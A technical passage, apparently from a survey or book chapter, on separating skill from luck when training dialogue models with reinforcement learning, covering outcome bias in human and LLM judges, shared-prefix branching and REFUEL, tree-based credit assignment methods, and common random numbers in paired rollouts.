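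Psychologists have studied more directly whether people can ignore luck. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students knew these figures and whether the operation succeeded. Across all the cases, they rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher when they turned out well. They rated the success higher in 44% of matched pairs and the failure higher in 9%. The ratings were equal in the rest, partly because many students remembered their earlier answers.

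Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. These effects are large (1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations), but they come from a single scenario. *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making* reports smaller differences for another doctor's decision, about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale.

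Telling raters that outcomes shouldn't matter may not be enough. Aiyer and colleagues found a difference of 0.75 points even among people who agreed that they shouldn't consider the outcome, although there were only 44 of them. Most participants thought that they should consider it. They may not see outcome bias as a mistake, so raters of conversations seem unlikely to avoid it unprompted.

Baron and Hershey recognize that an outcome can be legitimate evidence about a decision if the decision-maker knew things that the judge doesn't. This is a weaker reason to judge by the outcome in dialogue, where the rater can usually read everything the model had read. But a rater who doesn't know how users tend to react can still learn something from how this user reacted.

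Language models used as judges may have similar problems. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a known bias, fallacy oversight, in which a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and considers only whether the final result is correct. *trajectory-judge* (2026) found that a judge that read only the request and the final reply missed faults in an agent's work, but the same model could find them when told to check each step. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge was falsely told that an expert had found a file-sorting task unsuccessful. The judge confirmed that the agent had moved all 21 files, but still marked the requirement as unmet and gave the run 45%.

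These findings concern faulty steps and a false report of failure, not luck in how users reply. A direct test could copy the design of Aiyer and colleagues by showing judges the same conversation up to a particular model reply, varying what the user does next, and asking how good the reply was. If the ratings differ even when the judges know how often users react in each way, the judges have outcome bias.

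### Foresight or luck

Judging the model's choices removes luck only if the rater can predict how users will respond. On the grid, a person who knows the rules could in principle work out the value of every move. Nobody can do that for a conversation, and one reason for judging whole conversations is that it is hard to imagine what a reply will lead to.

Mistakes in these predictions don't average out if raters share them. Suppose raters believe that only 30% of users stay patient after a question, when the true figure is 50%. They would expect asking to succeed 46% of the time, compared with 50% for answering at once, so they would prefer answering at once, the worse opening, however many conversations they compared. Raters who judged only success or failure would still favor asking in 60% of the comparisons that had a winner. Judging outcomes therefore seems safer for pass-or-fail tasks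 with unfamiliar users, even though it understates the size of the difference. Judging choices is easier to justify when raters know the users well, or when an option that usually does slightly better sometimes goes badly wrong.

Real raters probably judge both the outcome and the model's choices to some degree. If raters in the example judged the model's choices correctly but gave luck half its full weight, asking would win about 57% of comparisons and training would give it a lead of 0.30. Even partly discounting luck would therefore remove about half of the error.

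Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting preferences about outcomes and preferences about choices separately. A rater judging outcomes would prefer winning a lottery to losing it, while a rater judging choices would say that buying the ticket was a bad idea. In dialogue, a trainer could ask which conversation left the user better off and, separately, which model replies were wiser given the information available at the time. The trainer would still need to check the answers to the second question against what users actually do.

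## Branching from a shared history

When nobody can predict how users will respond to a reply, a trainer can test it with shared-prefix branching. The trainer stops a conversation at some history s, has the model write two different replies, a and a′, continues each version to the end, and compares the results. The finished conversations are identical up to s, so the first difference between them is the model's reply. This method needs a user who can respond to both versions, which in practice nearly always means a simulated user.

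### Why the comparison is unbiased

Gao and colleagues built a training method, REFUEL, on the claim that the difference between the two final rewards is an unbiased estimate of the difference in Q between the first two replies that differ. The proof is short. Let R and R′ be the final rewards after a and a′. Once the model has sent a, the user's messages follow the transition rule T and the model's later replies follow the policy π, which is exactly the process that defines Q. So R has an average of Q(s, a), and R′ has an average of Q(s, a′). The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so

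E[R − R′ | s, a, a′] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = A(s, a) − A(s, a′).

The last step works because V(s) is the same for both replies and cancels.

If two conversations have already diverged, V doesn't cancel. Comparing a reply a at history s with a reply a′ at a different history s′ gives

Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a′) = [A(s, a) − A(s′, a′)] + [V(s) − V(s′)].

In the example with patient and impatient users, suppose the model asks both users a question, and one turns out patient and the other impatient. The second bracket is then 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70 before the model writes its second reply. Branching makes that bracket zero and also removes the confounding of later turns, because both second replies answer the same message from the same user.

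This proof requires that the model continue with the policy whose Q the trainer wants to know, that the user's messages follow the right T, and that nobody choose the turn or the replies based on how a continuation went. Some of the tree methods described below may violate the last condition. The two continuations don't have to be independent.

### What branching removes and what it leaves

In the earlier decomposition of the reward into skill and luck, the two conversations share the value at the start, the advantages of all earlier replies and all the luck before the branch, so these terms cancel in R − R′. The difference in advantage between the two replies remains, along with the model's own random choices at later turns and all the luck after the branch, starting with the user's response to a or a′.

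How much branching helps depends on where the conversations split. Branching at the opening prompt removes no luck because none has occurred yet. In the example, branching after the user's first message cuts the variance of the reward by about half, from 0.2475 to an average of 0.1225. Late branches therefore give cleaner comparisons, but they provide no information about the early replies.

The remaining luck averages out if the trainer runs several continuations of each reply. At the opening of the example, one continuation per reply gives a difference with a variance of 0.49. With K independent continuations per reply, each with a newly drawn user, the variance of the difference between the two averages is 0.49/K. For K = 8 that is 0.061, or a standard deviation of 0.25, still two and a half times the true difference of 0.10. Asking then comes out ahead in 56% of comparisons and answering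 at once in 25%, with ties in the rest. (Giving both branches the same random draws can reduce the noise further.)

However, a trainer doesn't need a reliable judgment at every branch, because the errors average out over many histories if the loss function is suitable.

### REFUEL's loss function

Each round of REFUEL looks for a policy that maximizes Q without moving far from the current policy, π_old:

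maximize E[Q(s, a)] − η KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_old(·|s)).

Here η is the price on movement, as before (the paper writes it as 1/η). As in the derivation by Xiong and colleagues, the best policy satisfies

η log[π(a|s) / π_old(a|s)] = Q(s, a) − η log Z(s).

where Z(s) is the normalizing constant at that history. Subtracting the same equation for a′ removes it, because both replies follow the same history. REFUEL then replaces the unknown difference in Q with the observed difference in rewards and minimizes the squared error:

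( η log[π(a|s) / π_old(a|s)] − η log[π(a′|s) / π_old(a′|s)] − (R − R′) )².

The best prediction under squared error is the average of the target, so luck after the branch adds noise to the fit but doesn't change what it converges to. Branching alone doesn't remove the bias in trajectory-level DPO, because DPO's sigmoid curve distorts the luck that comes after the branch. In the example where a success is worth 4 points, both conversations started from the same prompt, but DPO gave asking a lead of 0.19 instead of the 0.4 that squared loss gives. Averaging over eight continuations per reply before the judge gives a verdict would raise DPO's lead to 0.33.

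To collect data, Gao and colleagues draw a conversation length of up to five turns and one turn within it, both uniformly at random. The model talks to a simulated user until the end, then goes back to the chosen turn and produces a second continuation, so the first conversation serves as one of the two branches. Choosing the turn at random also ensures that the choice doesn't depend on how the conversation went, which is a required condition.

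The prefix comes from the current model, not from a fixed dataset. Gao and colleagues emphasize this because a model trained only on another model's histories may do badly when it has to continue from its own earlier replies.

### What the guarantee assumes

Gao and colleagues prove that after N rounds, at least one of the policies produced along the way satisfies

J(π\*) − J(π) ≤ O( H √(1/N) + H √(C_s C_a ε) ),

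where J is the average reward, H is the number of turns and π\* is any policy the trainer wants to compete with. The error ε measures how far the fitted differences are from the true differences in Q, on average over the model's own conversations. C_s is the largest ratio between how often π\* reaches a history and how often the model being trained does. C_a is the same ratio for replies.

If π\* uses a reply half the time and the current model uses it once in a thousand, C_a is at least 500. The guarantee therefore covers improvement toward behaviour the model already shows occasionally. It doesn't extend to the best possible policy, because the method has no strategy for finding replies the model never produces. The theorem also starts from a policy that picks replies uniformly at random, while real training starts from a capable language model. With five turns and two rounds, as in the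 experiments, the first term is already 3.5 before any constant, so the bound gives little information about them.

A more practical part of the theory is that the model has to represent only the differences between replies, not how promising each history is. Gao and colleagues construct a case in which a simple model can fit those differences perfectly, although its best fit to Q itself has a mean squared error of 1. In dialogue, a cooperative user may raise the expected reward of every reply, and REFUEL doesn't have to learn the size of that increase.

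### Credit depends on the later turns

A branch estimates Q, the value of a reply given how this model usually continues the conversation, so a question earns no credit if the model ignores the answer. REFUEL chooses turns from the whole conversation and collects new data in each round, so its estimates can be updated as the model improves. But credit from an old round can be wrong for the new model, and two rounds leave little time for one improvement to make another worthwhile.

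### Experiments with a simulated user

In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model talked to a user simulated by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The conversations began with prompts from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning tasks, and a separate reward model scored each conversation as a whole. GPT-4 then compared 500 conversations from the trained model with those of the original model, and the table gives the percentage that the trained model won.

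| Method | Histories used in training | Turns trained | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFUEL, second round | Its own | Any | 55.2 | 58.8 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Same loss | Its own | Last | 55.2 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Same loss | Dataset | Any | 58.3 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| DPO | Dataset | Any | 57.4 | 51.6 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | – | – | 70.4 | 61.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

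REFUEL did best among the trained models on average, and its lead came from the later turns. It also beat the much larger Llama 3.1 model at the fourth and fifth turns, though Llama 3.1 did better over the whole conversation. The differences between methods are small for a test of 500 conversations, where a single win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points and an average over five turns has a standard error between 1.0 and 2.2 points.

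The results are compatible with a bias from passing luck through the sigmoid curve. When training covered only the last turn of dataset conversations, so that no user message followed the branch, DPO and the squared loss scored almost the same (51.6 and 51.5). When training covered any turn, DPO fell 1.5 points behind the squared loss. The gap could also arise because DPO discards the size of each difference in reward, or by chance.

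In a second experiment, the user's questions came from existing datasets and were fixed in advance, so both branches received identical messages whatever the model wrote. REFUEL still won 79.6% of comparisons with the original model on UltraInteract, against 73.4% for the best alternative, and 82.8% against 80.2% on a dataset of human conversations with an assistant. This suggests that much of REFUEL's advantage does not depend on removing chance differences in the user's replies, and that training on the model's own histories seems to help by itself. Gao and colleagues did not vary how unpredictable the user was in either experiment, so the share of the gain that comes from removing those differences is unknown.

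### Trees with many branches

Branches can themselves split, so that the conversations form a tree. Much of the recent work on such trees concerns agents that search for information or act in simulated environments.

One advantage of branching is that it takes less compute. If generating a prefix takes Cp and each continuation takes Cc, then K separate conversations take K(Cp + Cc), while K branches from one prefix take Cp + K·Cc. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* that this saves (K − 1)Cp. For a ten-turn conversation with eight branches after the fifth turn, the model writes 45 turns instead of 80. In dialogue the formula understates the benefit, because eight separate conversations would almost never pass through the same history and so wouldn't provide the same comparison.

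Testing every turn still takes a lot of computation. Comparing two replies at each of ten turns, with eight continuations per reply, requires 880 model turns, equivalent to 88 complete conversations, plus the user simulator's turns. Tree methods therefore branch at only a few turns, and they differ mainly in how they choose these turns and use the results.

### Where to branch

The simplest way to choose where to branch is at random. Tree-GRPO, which combines group-relative training with a tree, expands randomly selected turns. Random branching wastes effort when the outcome is no longer in doubt. *WEIR* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in a simulated household environment, 41.2% of uniformly placed branches started where the chance of success was already below 10% or above 90%.

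*AT2PO* (Zong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) branches where the model's output was most uncertain. It scores each turn by the average surprise of its tokens (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave them) and subtracts a penalty if the same point already has several branches. It first generates ten complete attempts at a task, then adds six branches in each of two rounds. Branches start halfway through an attempt on average, so the resulting 22 attempts take about as much computation as 16 separate ones.

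Branching where a model's output is uncertain can miss the important decisions. A model may give similar probabilities to two phrasings of the same apology, yet a high probability to a reply that skips a question it should have asked. In Nomand and colleagues' tests, branching at uncertain turns led to hopeless situations even more often than uniform branching did (31.5% against 27.4%), because stuck agents produced loops of uncertain output.

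Other methods look for turns that changed the chance of success. *TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer before and after each turn. Where this probability drops, it returns to the point before that turn and tries two new versions of it. It then continues one of them, favouring the one that makes the correct answer more likely. WEIR trains a network to estimate V and favours turns where the estimate changes sharply but the outcome is still uncertain. Its score multiplies v(1 − v), where v is the estimated chance of success, by a term that grows with the size of the change and is larger for places the agent has rarely visited.

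In dialogue, a drop in value is an unreliable basis for choosing turns, because the change from V(sₜ) to V(sₜ₊₁) is the reply's advantage plus the luck of how the user responds. If the model in the example asks an impatient user a question, V falls from 0.55 to 0.25, although asking was the better opening. Choosing turns by their drops would often select them because the user was unhelpful.

Besides wasting effort, this can make the worse reply look better. Suppose the trainer branches only when the assistant asked a question and the user was impatient. The trainer returns to the opening, has the assistant answer at once with a newly drawn user, and compares the result with the original conversation. The original conversations succeed 25% of the time and the new ones 50%, so answering at once seems better by 0.25, although it is actually worse by 0.10. Running new continuations for both replies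 would fix this, because the comparison would no longer include the original conversations, which were selected for their impatient users.

TreeHCA corrects for part of its selection. If one of two candidate turns had a 75% chance of being continued and the other had 25%, their results get weights of 1/(2 × 0.75) ≈ 0.67 and 1/(2 × 0.25) = 2, which makes the expected result equal to the plain average of the two. This is exact for the choice between new candidates. The weighting used in training also includes the original turn, which was chosen for its low score, and the exact proof doesn't extend to that weighting. This may do little harm in search tasks, since the same query to a fixed index should return the same passages. Users don't reply that consistently, and most conversations don't have a single correct answer whose likelihood one could track.

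In their method TriGRPO, Zhao and colleagues create a branch when an attempt reaches a state that an earlier successful attempt also passed through and is about to act differently. The branch takes the successful attempt's action instead. They prove that this never lowers the expected chance of success. The average improvement is Var[Q(s, a)] / V(s), with the variance taken over the actions the policy might choose. In the example with patient and impatient users, that is 0.0025 / 0.55, or less than half a percentage point. When luck decides most outcomes, a successful conversation is weak evidence of which opening was better. The method also needs exact matches between states, which are common among a few household commands and very rare among free-form conversations.

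### Passing results back up the tree

Once every branch has ended, a tree method turns the final rewards into credit for individual turns. The natural approach is to work backwards, setting each turn's value to an average over the branches that follow it. AT²PO gives more weight to branches where the model was more uncertain, and TreeHCA gives more weight to those its selection rule disfavoured.

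Zong and colleagues got 48.8% accuracy when they used each turn's value directly as its credit, and 45.8% when they subtracted the value of the turn before, as the definition of the advantage suggests. The subtraction likely lowered accuracy because most turns in their trees have only one continuation. Such a turn has the same estimated value as its successor, so the subtraction gives the successor no credit. Using the value directly gives every turn some signal, but the signal includes luck from before that turn.

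TriGRPO takes the opposite approach and uses the difference between two branches' results to credit only what the model wrote after they separated. When Zhao and colleagues also passed the average result back to the shared prefix, success in the household tasks fell from 93.8% to 88.3%. Success was about as low (87.5%) when they randomly assigned those averages to the wrong prefixes, so the averages seem to have carried little useful information about the turns they were meant to reward. However, TriGRPO usually compares only two outcomes at a branch, so its credit is as noisy as a comparison of a single pair of conversations.

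### How much the trees helped

The household tasks in the table come from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The search questions require an agent to combine information from several searches. Tree-GRPO's figures come from Zhao and colleagues' rerun.

| Method | Where it branches | Task and model size | Result | Best rival in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-GRPO | Random turns | Household, 7 billion | 77.3% | 77.6% (GRPO without a tree)\* |
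| AT²PO | Uncertain turns | Search, 4 billion | 48.8% | 47.0% |
| TreeHCA | Before the correct answer becomes less likely | Search, 4 billion | 48.5% | 47.6% (AT²PO) |
| TriGRPO | Where a successful attempt acted differently | Household, 7 billion | 93.8% | 91.0% |
| WEIR | Undecided turns with large changes in value | Household, 7 billion | 87.8% | 84.3% |

\* For Tree-GRPO the comparison is with ordinary GRPO, since it wasn't the method under study.

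Using a tree does not guarantee better results. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, Tree-GRPO scored 86.7% against ordinary GRPO's 72.8% with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, but the lead shrank with a model of 3 billion and disappeared with one of 7 billion. Zong and colleagues found that it did worse than GRPO on search questions with a 7-billion-parameter model (39.8% against 44.5%). Its training collapsed with some other models, which they traced mainly to software that converted the model's tokens to text and back and sometimes produced different tokens. Researchers with competing methods ran these tests, so the results may not show Tree-GRPO at its best.

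The improvements from branching in better places are also modest. Zong and colleagues added the parts of AT²PO one at a time. A randomly branched tree with the ordinary GRPO loss scored 45.4%, slightly below the 46.0% of GRPO without a tree. Most of the gain came from a different loss function, which raised the score to 47.8%. Branching at uncertain turns then raised it to 48.3%, and assigning credit to individual turns raised it to 48.8%.

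Mukherjee and colleagues compared three rules for choosing where to branch, keeping other conditions equal. On one set of search questions, accuracy was 51.8% with their own rule, 51.2% when branching at uncertain turns and 49.0% when branching at random turns. These differences are uncertain because they did only one training run per rule, and the standard deviation between runs on the same questions was 2.3 points in their main experiment. The overall lead of their method, TreeHCA, over AT²PO is also uncertain. TreeHCA scored 48.5%, while AT²PO scored 47.6% when they ran it and 48.8% in its own paper. TreeHCA also took 9 to 11% longer to train.

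TriGRPO's gains are larger, but they come mostly from comparing each attempt with the agent's past record on the same and similar tasks, which doesn't involve branching. Removing that comparison lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate by 11.9 points, while removing the credit from branches lowered it by 4.0 points. TriGRPO also used up to 39% fewer tokens than Tree-GRPO. With a different family of models, TriGRPO scored 84.4%, compared with 87.5% for a method without guided branches.

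None of these five sets of results involves a user who replies at random. The tests used search engines, household simulations and, for WEIR, a simulated web shop. Almost all the randomness after a branch came from the model, so the results are evidence about crediting a model's choices, but not about separating the effects of those choices from the effects of a user's replies. REFUEL's simulated user is closer to this problem, as is the partner in the social simulations that Ma and colleagues used for segment-level preference training. Nomand and colleagues also mention a tree method for medical dialogue.

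### A case where trees did harm

*Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested trees in a setting where user replies do vary. An assistant built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had to find out what a simulated user wanted and recommend a suitable book, game or local business. The simulated users had personalities inferred from real product reviews.

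ECPO revises individual replies instead of branching the conversation. A simulated user rates each reply from 0 to 5 for flexibility, coherence and guidance, and explains what was missing. If the rating is too low, another language model rewrites the reply using that explanation. DPO then trains the assistant to prefer the rewrite to the original.

For 500 recommendation tasks, ECPO needed 500 conversations. Two methods that simulated trees needed 2,500, and they left the assistant less engaging than it had been before this stage of training. Feng and colleagues suspect that noise in the simulated continuations caused this. That is plausible, since each task had only five conversations, spread over several turns and replies. In the example with patient and impatient users, comparing one continuation of each opening picks the wrong opening in 40% of the comparisons that don't tie. REFUEL's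 pairs are equally noisy, but its loss function averages the noise, and it may have had more pairs to average over.

The experiment doesn't establish that noise caused the difference, because ECPO also used better replies from another model, while the tree methods could choose only among the assistant's own. When Feng and colleagues based the rewrites on one general set of instructions instead of the simulated user's explanations, the assistant's win rate against a stronger GPT-based assistant still rose from 48% to 54% for books and from 42% to 54% for games. For local businesses it rose only from 47% to 48%, whereas the full method reached 63%.

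ECPO was also evaluated on much the same qualities it was trained for. Its success rate at recommending the right item rose only from 54% to 56% for books and from 44% to 45% for businesses, and didn't change for games. Rating single replies avoids the noise of later turns by ignoring them, so it can miss the value of a question that helps only at the end of the conversation. The result is good evidence against building trees from a handful of noisy continuations, but weaker evidence that immediate ratings are a better measure of what a reply achieves.

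### Real people can't be reset

Gao and colleagues call returning to an earlier point "trivially achievable" for text generation, and it is for the model, which can continue from the first part of the transcript. But a person who has read one reply will answer a second version knowing what happened after the first. Actions in the world, such as issuing a refund, can be just as hard to undo. Both WEIR and TriGRPO require environments that can return to an earlier state.

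If somebody else continues the conversation from the transcript, the proof no longer applies. The new person didn't write the earlier messages and may not share the original user's needs or patience, so their reply comes from a different distribution than T(u | s, a).

At the opening turn, a service can branch from what amounts to a shared prompt without a reset, by randomly giving one of two openings to people who arrive with the same kind of request. At later turns, it can randomize the reply, as a micro-randomized trial does. That estimates an average effect over many histories, but it can't show which of two replies was better at a given point with a given user.

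Keeping the real conversation as one branch and simulating only the alternative is riskier than simulating both. Suppose 80% of simulated users are patient, compared with 50% of real ones. Simulated users who get an immediate answer then succeed 71% of the time and real users who get a question only 60%, so answering immediately looks better by 11 points. Simulating both branches would inflate both success rates equally and leave the difference correct.

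The errors cancel here only because asking helps patient and impatient users equally. If it helped one group more, simulating both branches would also give the wrong difference, so the value of branching depends on how closely simulated users' replies match those of real users.

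## Giving compared conversations the same random draws

Branching gives two conversations the same history up to the split, but chance still affects each continuation separately. A developer who simulates the user can remove some of these chance differences by using the same random numbers for both alternatives, because the developer controls the simulator's random-number generator. This technique is called common random numbers. Sakib traces it to a 1953 paper on Monte Carlo computation and mentions two later uses in reinforcement learning. PEGASUS, from 2000, fixes a simulator's random numbers while it searches for a good policy. The "vine" version of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), from 2015, uses common random numbers to compare actions.

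If X and Y are the final rewards of the two conversations, then

Var(X − Y) = Var X + Var Y − 2 Cov(X, Y).

Each conversation on its own still gets a randomly drawn user, so the averages of X and Y and their average difference stay the same. With separate users, the covariance is zero. If the conversations share a user, and users who raise one reward tend to raise the other, the covariance is positive and the difference is less noisy.

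In the example with patient and impatient users, a user's patience raises or lowers each opening's chance of success by 0.35 from its average. Giving both conversations a user of the same patience produces a covariance of 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225, which lowers the variance of the difference from 0.49 to 0.245. The last column of the table shows how many pairs an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting the true difference of 0.10 at the 5% significance level.

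| What the conversations share | Variance | Asking wins | Answering wins | Wrong verdicts, ignoring ties | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.49 | 30% | 20% | 40% | About 384 |
| The user's patience | 0.245 | 17.75% | 7.75% | 30% | About 192 |
| Patience and all later draws | 0.09 | 10% | 0% | 0% | About 71 |

In the bottom row, the conversations also share the random number between 0 and 1 that decides whether each one succeeds, given its chance of success. Asking then never loses, because it has the higher chance with both types of user. The table also shows that sharing patience raises the proportion of ties from 50% to 74.5%, so the trainer gets fewer verdicts, although the ones it gets are better.

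Sharing can also increase the variance. Suppose that answering at once succeeded with 15% of patient users and 85% of impatient ones, while asking worked as before. The average difference would still be 0.10, but a shared user who made one conversation more likely to succeed would make the other less likely to, so sharing would raise the variance from 0.49 to 0.735.

The two conversations should share the random number used to generate a user's message, not the message itself. In the earlier example about missing details, users supply them with probability 0.8 after a question and 0.3 after an immediate answer. Suppose both conversations use the same random number between 0 and 1, and the user gives the details if it is below the probability for that conversation. Then 30% of users give the details either way, 50% do so only after a question, and 20% never do. The comparison still includes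 the question's full benefit of 0.25. Copying the user's message from one conversation into the other would remove that benefit from the comparison, just as matching on the message does.

Pairing doesn't remove the bias that the sigmoid causes in trajectory-level DPO. In every row of the table, asking wins 10 percentage points more often than it loses. If the judge breaks ties with a coin toss, DPO therefore gives asking the same lead in all three cases. When a success is worth 4 points, that lead is 0.19 instead of 0.4. Discarding ties makes the lead depend on what the conversations share. With a judge who always picks the success, the lead is 0.41 with separate users and 0.83 with shared patience, and it grows without limit when the conversations share everything. REFUEL's squared loss avoids this problem.

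### Paired rollouts

Sakib studied this kind of sharing in group-relative training. In a paired group, all rollouts (complete attempts at the same task) get the same schedule of environment draws, while the model's own choices remain independent. Each new group gets a new schedule.

To see whether this biases training, let Sᵢ be the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make rollout i more likely. Formally, Sᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability of everything the model wrote in that rollout, and researchers call it the score. A group of G rollouts produces the update

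g = (1/G) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − bᵢ) Sᵢ,

where the baseline bᵢ is the average reward of the other G − 1 rollouts. This is the leave-one-out estimator. For any fixed schedule, Sᵢ averages to zero over the model's random choices, because making some replies more likely makes others less likely. The baseline depends only on the schedule and the other rollouts, so bᵢSᵢ averages to zero as well. That leaves the average of RᵢSᵢ, which is the true gradient of the expected reward. Pairing makes bᵢ correlated with Rᵢ, but the argument never requires them to be independent.

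GRPO subtracts an average that includes the rollout's own reward, which multiplies the expected update by (G − 1)/G with or without pairing. It also divides by the group's standard deviation, and the proof doesn't hold for this step. The standard deviation depends on Rᵢ, and pairing changes how the rewards in a group vary together, so the two designs can have different expected updates. In a small example that Sakib worked out exactly, the expected updates' sizes were 0.3905 and 0.3918.

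Pairing multiplies the variance of the difference between two rewards by 1 − λ, where λ, the luck share, is the fraction of reward variance that the environment's draws explain. In rollouts from Sakib's untrained model, pairing reduced the variance from 0.338 to 0.223. In one of the trained models, it reduced the variance from 0.327 to 0.148.

Pairing makes it harder to measure how well the model does on average, because the rollouts in a group share the same random draws. If λ is 0.35, eight paired rollouts are only as informative about average success as 2.3 independent ones.

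### When cleaner comparisons give noisier updates

Training depends on the update g, and a less noisy reward difference doesn't guarantee a less noisy update. Sakib derived the exact condition for one kind of noise, a grader that records a true success as a failure with probability q. In a paired group, this error affects every success or none of them. Let rᵢ be the true result of rollout i, g_c the update without grading errors, and S̄ the group's average score. Compared with independent errors, pairing changes the total variance of the update by

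q(1 − q) { E‖g_c‖² − (1/G²) E Σᵢ rᵢ‖Sᵢ − S̄‖² }.

Pairing helps if the expression in braces is negative. The first term is the squared size of the whole error-free update, which a shared error removes entirely. The second adds up the squared sizes of the successful rollouts' individual contributions, because independent errors remove them one at a time. If the scores all have the same length and are at right angles to one another, pairing helps in any group with at least two true successes. If the successful rollouts all push the model in the same direction, their contributions reinforce one another, and losing them together is worse than losing them separately.

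Sakib's counterexample has one parameter and two equally likely actions, one of which is always right. With groups of eight and a 10% error rate, pairing lowers the variance of reward differences by 9%, from 0.495 to 0.450, but more than doubles the variance of the update, from 0.0026 to 0.0058.

The same mathematics applies to a dialogue in which asking always succeeds and answering at once always fails, except that one user in ten leaves regardless of what the model does. If all the conversations in a group share a user who leaves, they all fail and the group provides no training signal. If each conversation has its own user, most groups lose at most one or two conversations this way, and the rest still show that asking is better.

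Pairing works much better in the example with patient and impatient users. For a one-parameter model that chooses between the two openings with equal probability, again in groups of eight, sharing the user's patience halves the variance of the update, from 0.0067 to 0.0034. Asking is better by 0.10 with either type of user, so the model can learn from every group that asking is better. Pairing is therefore most useful when the shared draw raises or lowers all the rewards by similar amounts, and it can do harm when the draw decides whether the model's choice matters.

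### A pre-registered experiment

Sakib tested pairing with the same 2-billion-parameter model and simulated back office as in the luck-share measurements. Each design used three random seeds, and training ran for 100 steps with 24 groups of eight rollouts each. Some runs had the same tool faults as before, and others had a grader that wrongly failed 10% of successes. Sakib registered the success criteria before starting 13 of the 14 runs and disclosed that the other was a pilot that had already finished. To meet the criteria, pairing had to raise average success over training by at least 0.03 for each kind of noise, with an improvement for every seed.

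| | Tool faults | Grader errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference during training (95% interval) | +0.037 (−0.004 to +0.078) | +0.003 (−0.029 to +0.033) |
| Difference for each seed | +0.054, −0.002, +0.059 | +0.001, +0.020, −0.013 |
| Met the criterion | No | No |
| Final success, paired and independent | 66.8% and 61.8% | 89.4% and 88.0% |
| Reduction in gradient variance | 40–63% | 21–30% |

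The final success rates for the tool-fault runs come from tests with the same kinds of faults, and those for the grader-error runs come from tests without faults.

Under tool faults, pairing missed the criterion because of one seed, but final success was higher with pairing for all three seeds, by 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 percentage points. These gains are encouraging, but three seeds are too few to be confident in them. On a separate test in which the first attempt at every change to a record failed, the paired models were ahead by an average of 5.4 points midway through training, with an interval from −1.0 to +12.2.

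Pairing may have had little room to improve results under grader errors, because models trained without noise finished at 89.9%, only about two points above those trained with independent errors. Sakib also repeated one paired run on a different type of processor, and its average success during training rose from 0.852 to 0.902, far more than the 0.003 difference between the designs.

Sakib measured the reductions in gradient variance on eight versions of the model, the untrained one and seven saved during two of the paired tool-fault runs. One of those runs used the seed with the slightly negative result. At every checkpoint after the start, pairing lowered its gradient variance under tool faults by 48 to 63%, yet it learned no faster than its counterpart with independent draws. These measurements left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With that division and the weights used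 in training, pairing still lowered the variance in 15 of 16 measurements.

The main drawback of pairing was that more groups produced no update because all eight rollouts had the same reward. Under tool faults, this happened in 52 to 54% of paired groups, compared with about 13% of independent groups. Every rollout succeeded in roughly 30% of the paired groups, and every rollout failed in most of the other paired groups with equal rewards. Pairing also reduced the number of fault schedules covered in each training step from 192 to 24.

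Sakib's data don't show how much useful information these groups would have contained with separate draws. Some of the differences in reward would have been misleading. With independent grader errors, 55.8% of the groups in which all eight rollouts had really succeeded still showed differences in reward, and pairing eliminated these false differences. When one of eight successful rollouts is wrongly marked as a failure, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.47 and each of the others +0.35, so the model learns to avoid a correct attempt.

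### The same seed is not the same user

One way to pair conversations is to give the simulator the same random seed, the starting number from which a generator produces its sequence. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026), for example, uses a single seed for the agent, the simulated user and the branching. This helps to make a run repeatable, but it doesn't keep two users' draws aligned once the agent's replies differ. A language model typically uses a new draw for every token it writes. If the user's first message has 12 tokens in one conversation and 9 in the other, their second messages start at different places in the sequence, and the draws no longer match.

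*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simulated epidemic. The program draws a random number to decide whether the first person gets infected. If so, it draws another for the incubation period, then moves on to the second person. Vaccinating the first person can prevent the infection and skip the incubation draw, so the second person gets the second number in the sequence instead of the third. This can change whether the second person falls ill, for no medical reason. Even a placebo can change what happens to everyone else if the program draws a random number to check whether it worked.

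Each scenario still has the right average, but the pairs no longer match. The covariance becomes unpredictable, and if it turns negative, sharing a seed makes the comparison noisier than using separate seeds.

Buffalo and colleagues recommend event-keyed draws, which compute each random number from the seed and the name of the event:

U_e = g(seed, event e).

An event then gets the same random number whatever happened before it. Sakib's simulator names a tool fault by the tool, the record involved and how many times that event has occurred. The name leaves out free text, so rewording a request doesn't change whether the tool fails.

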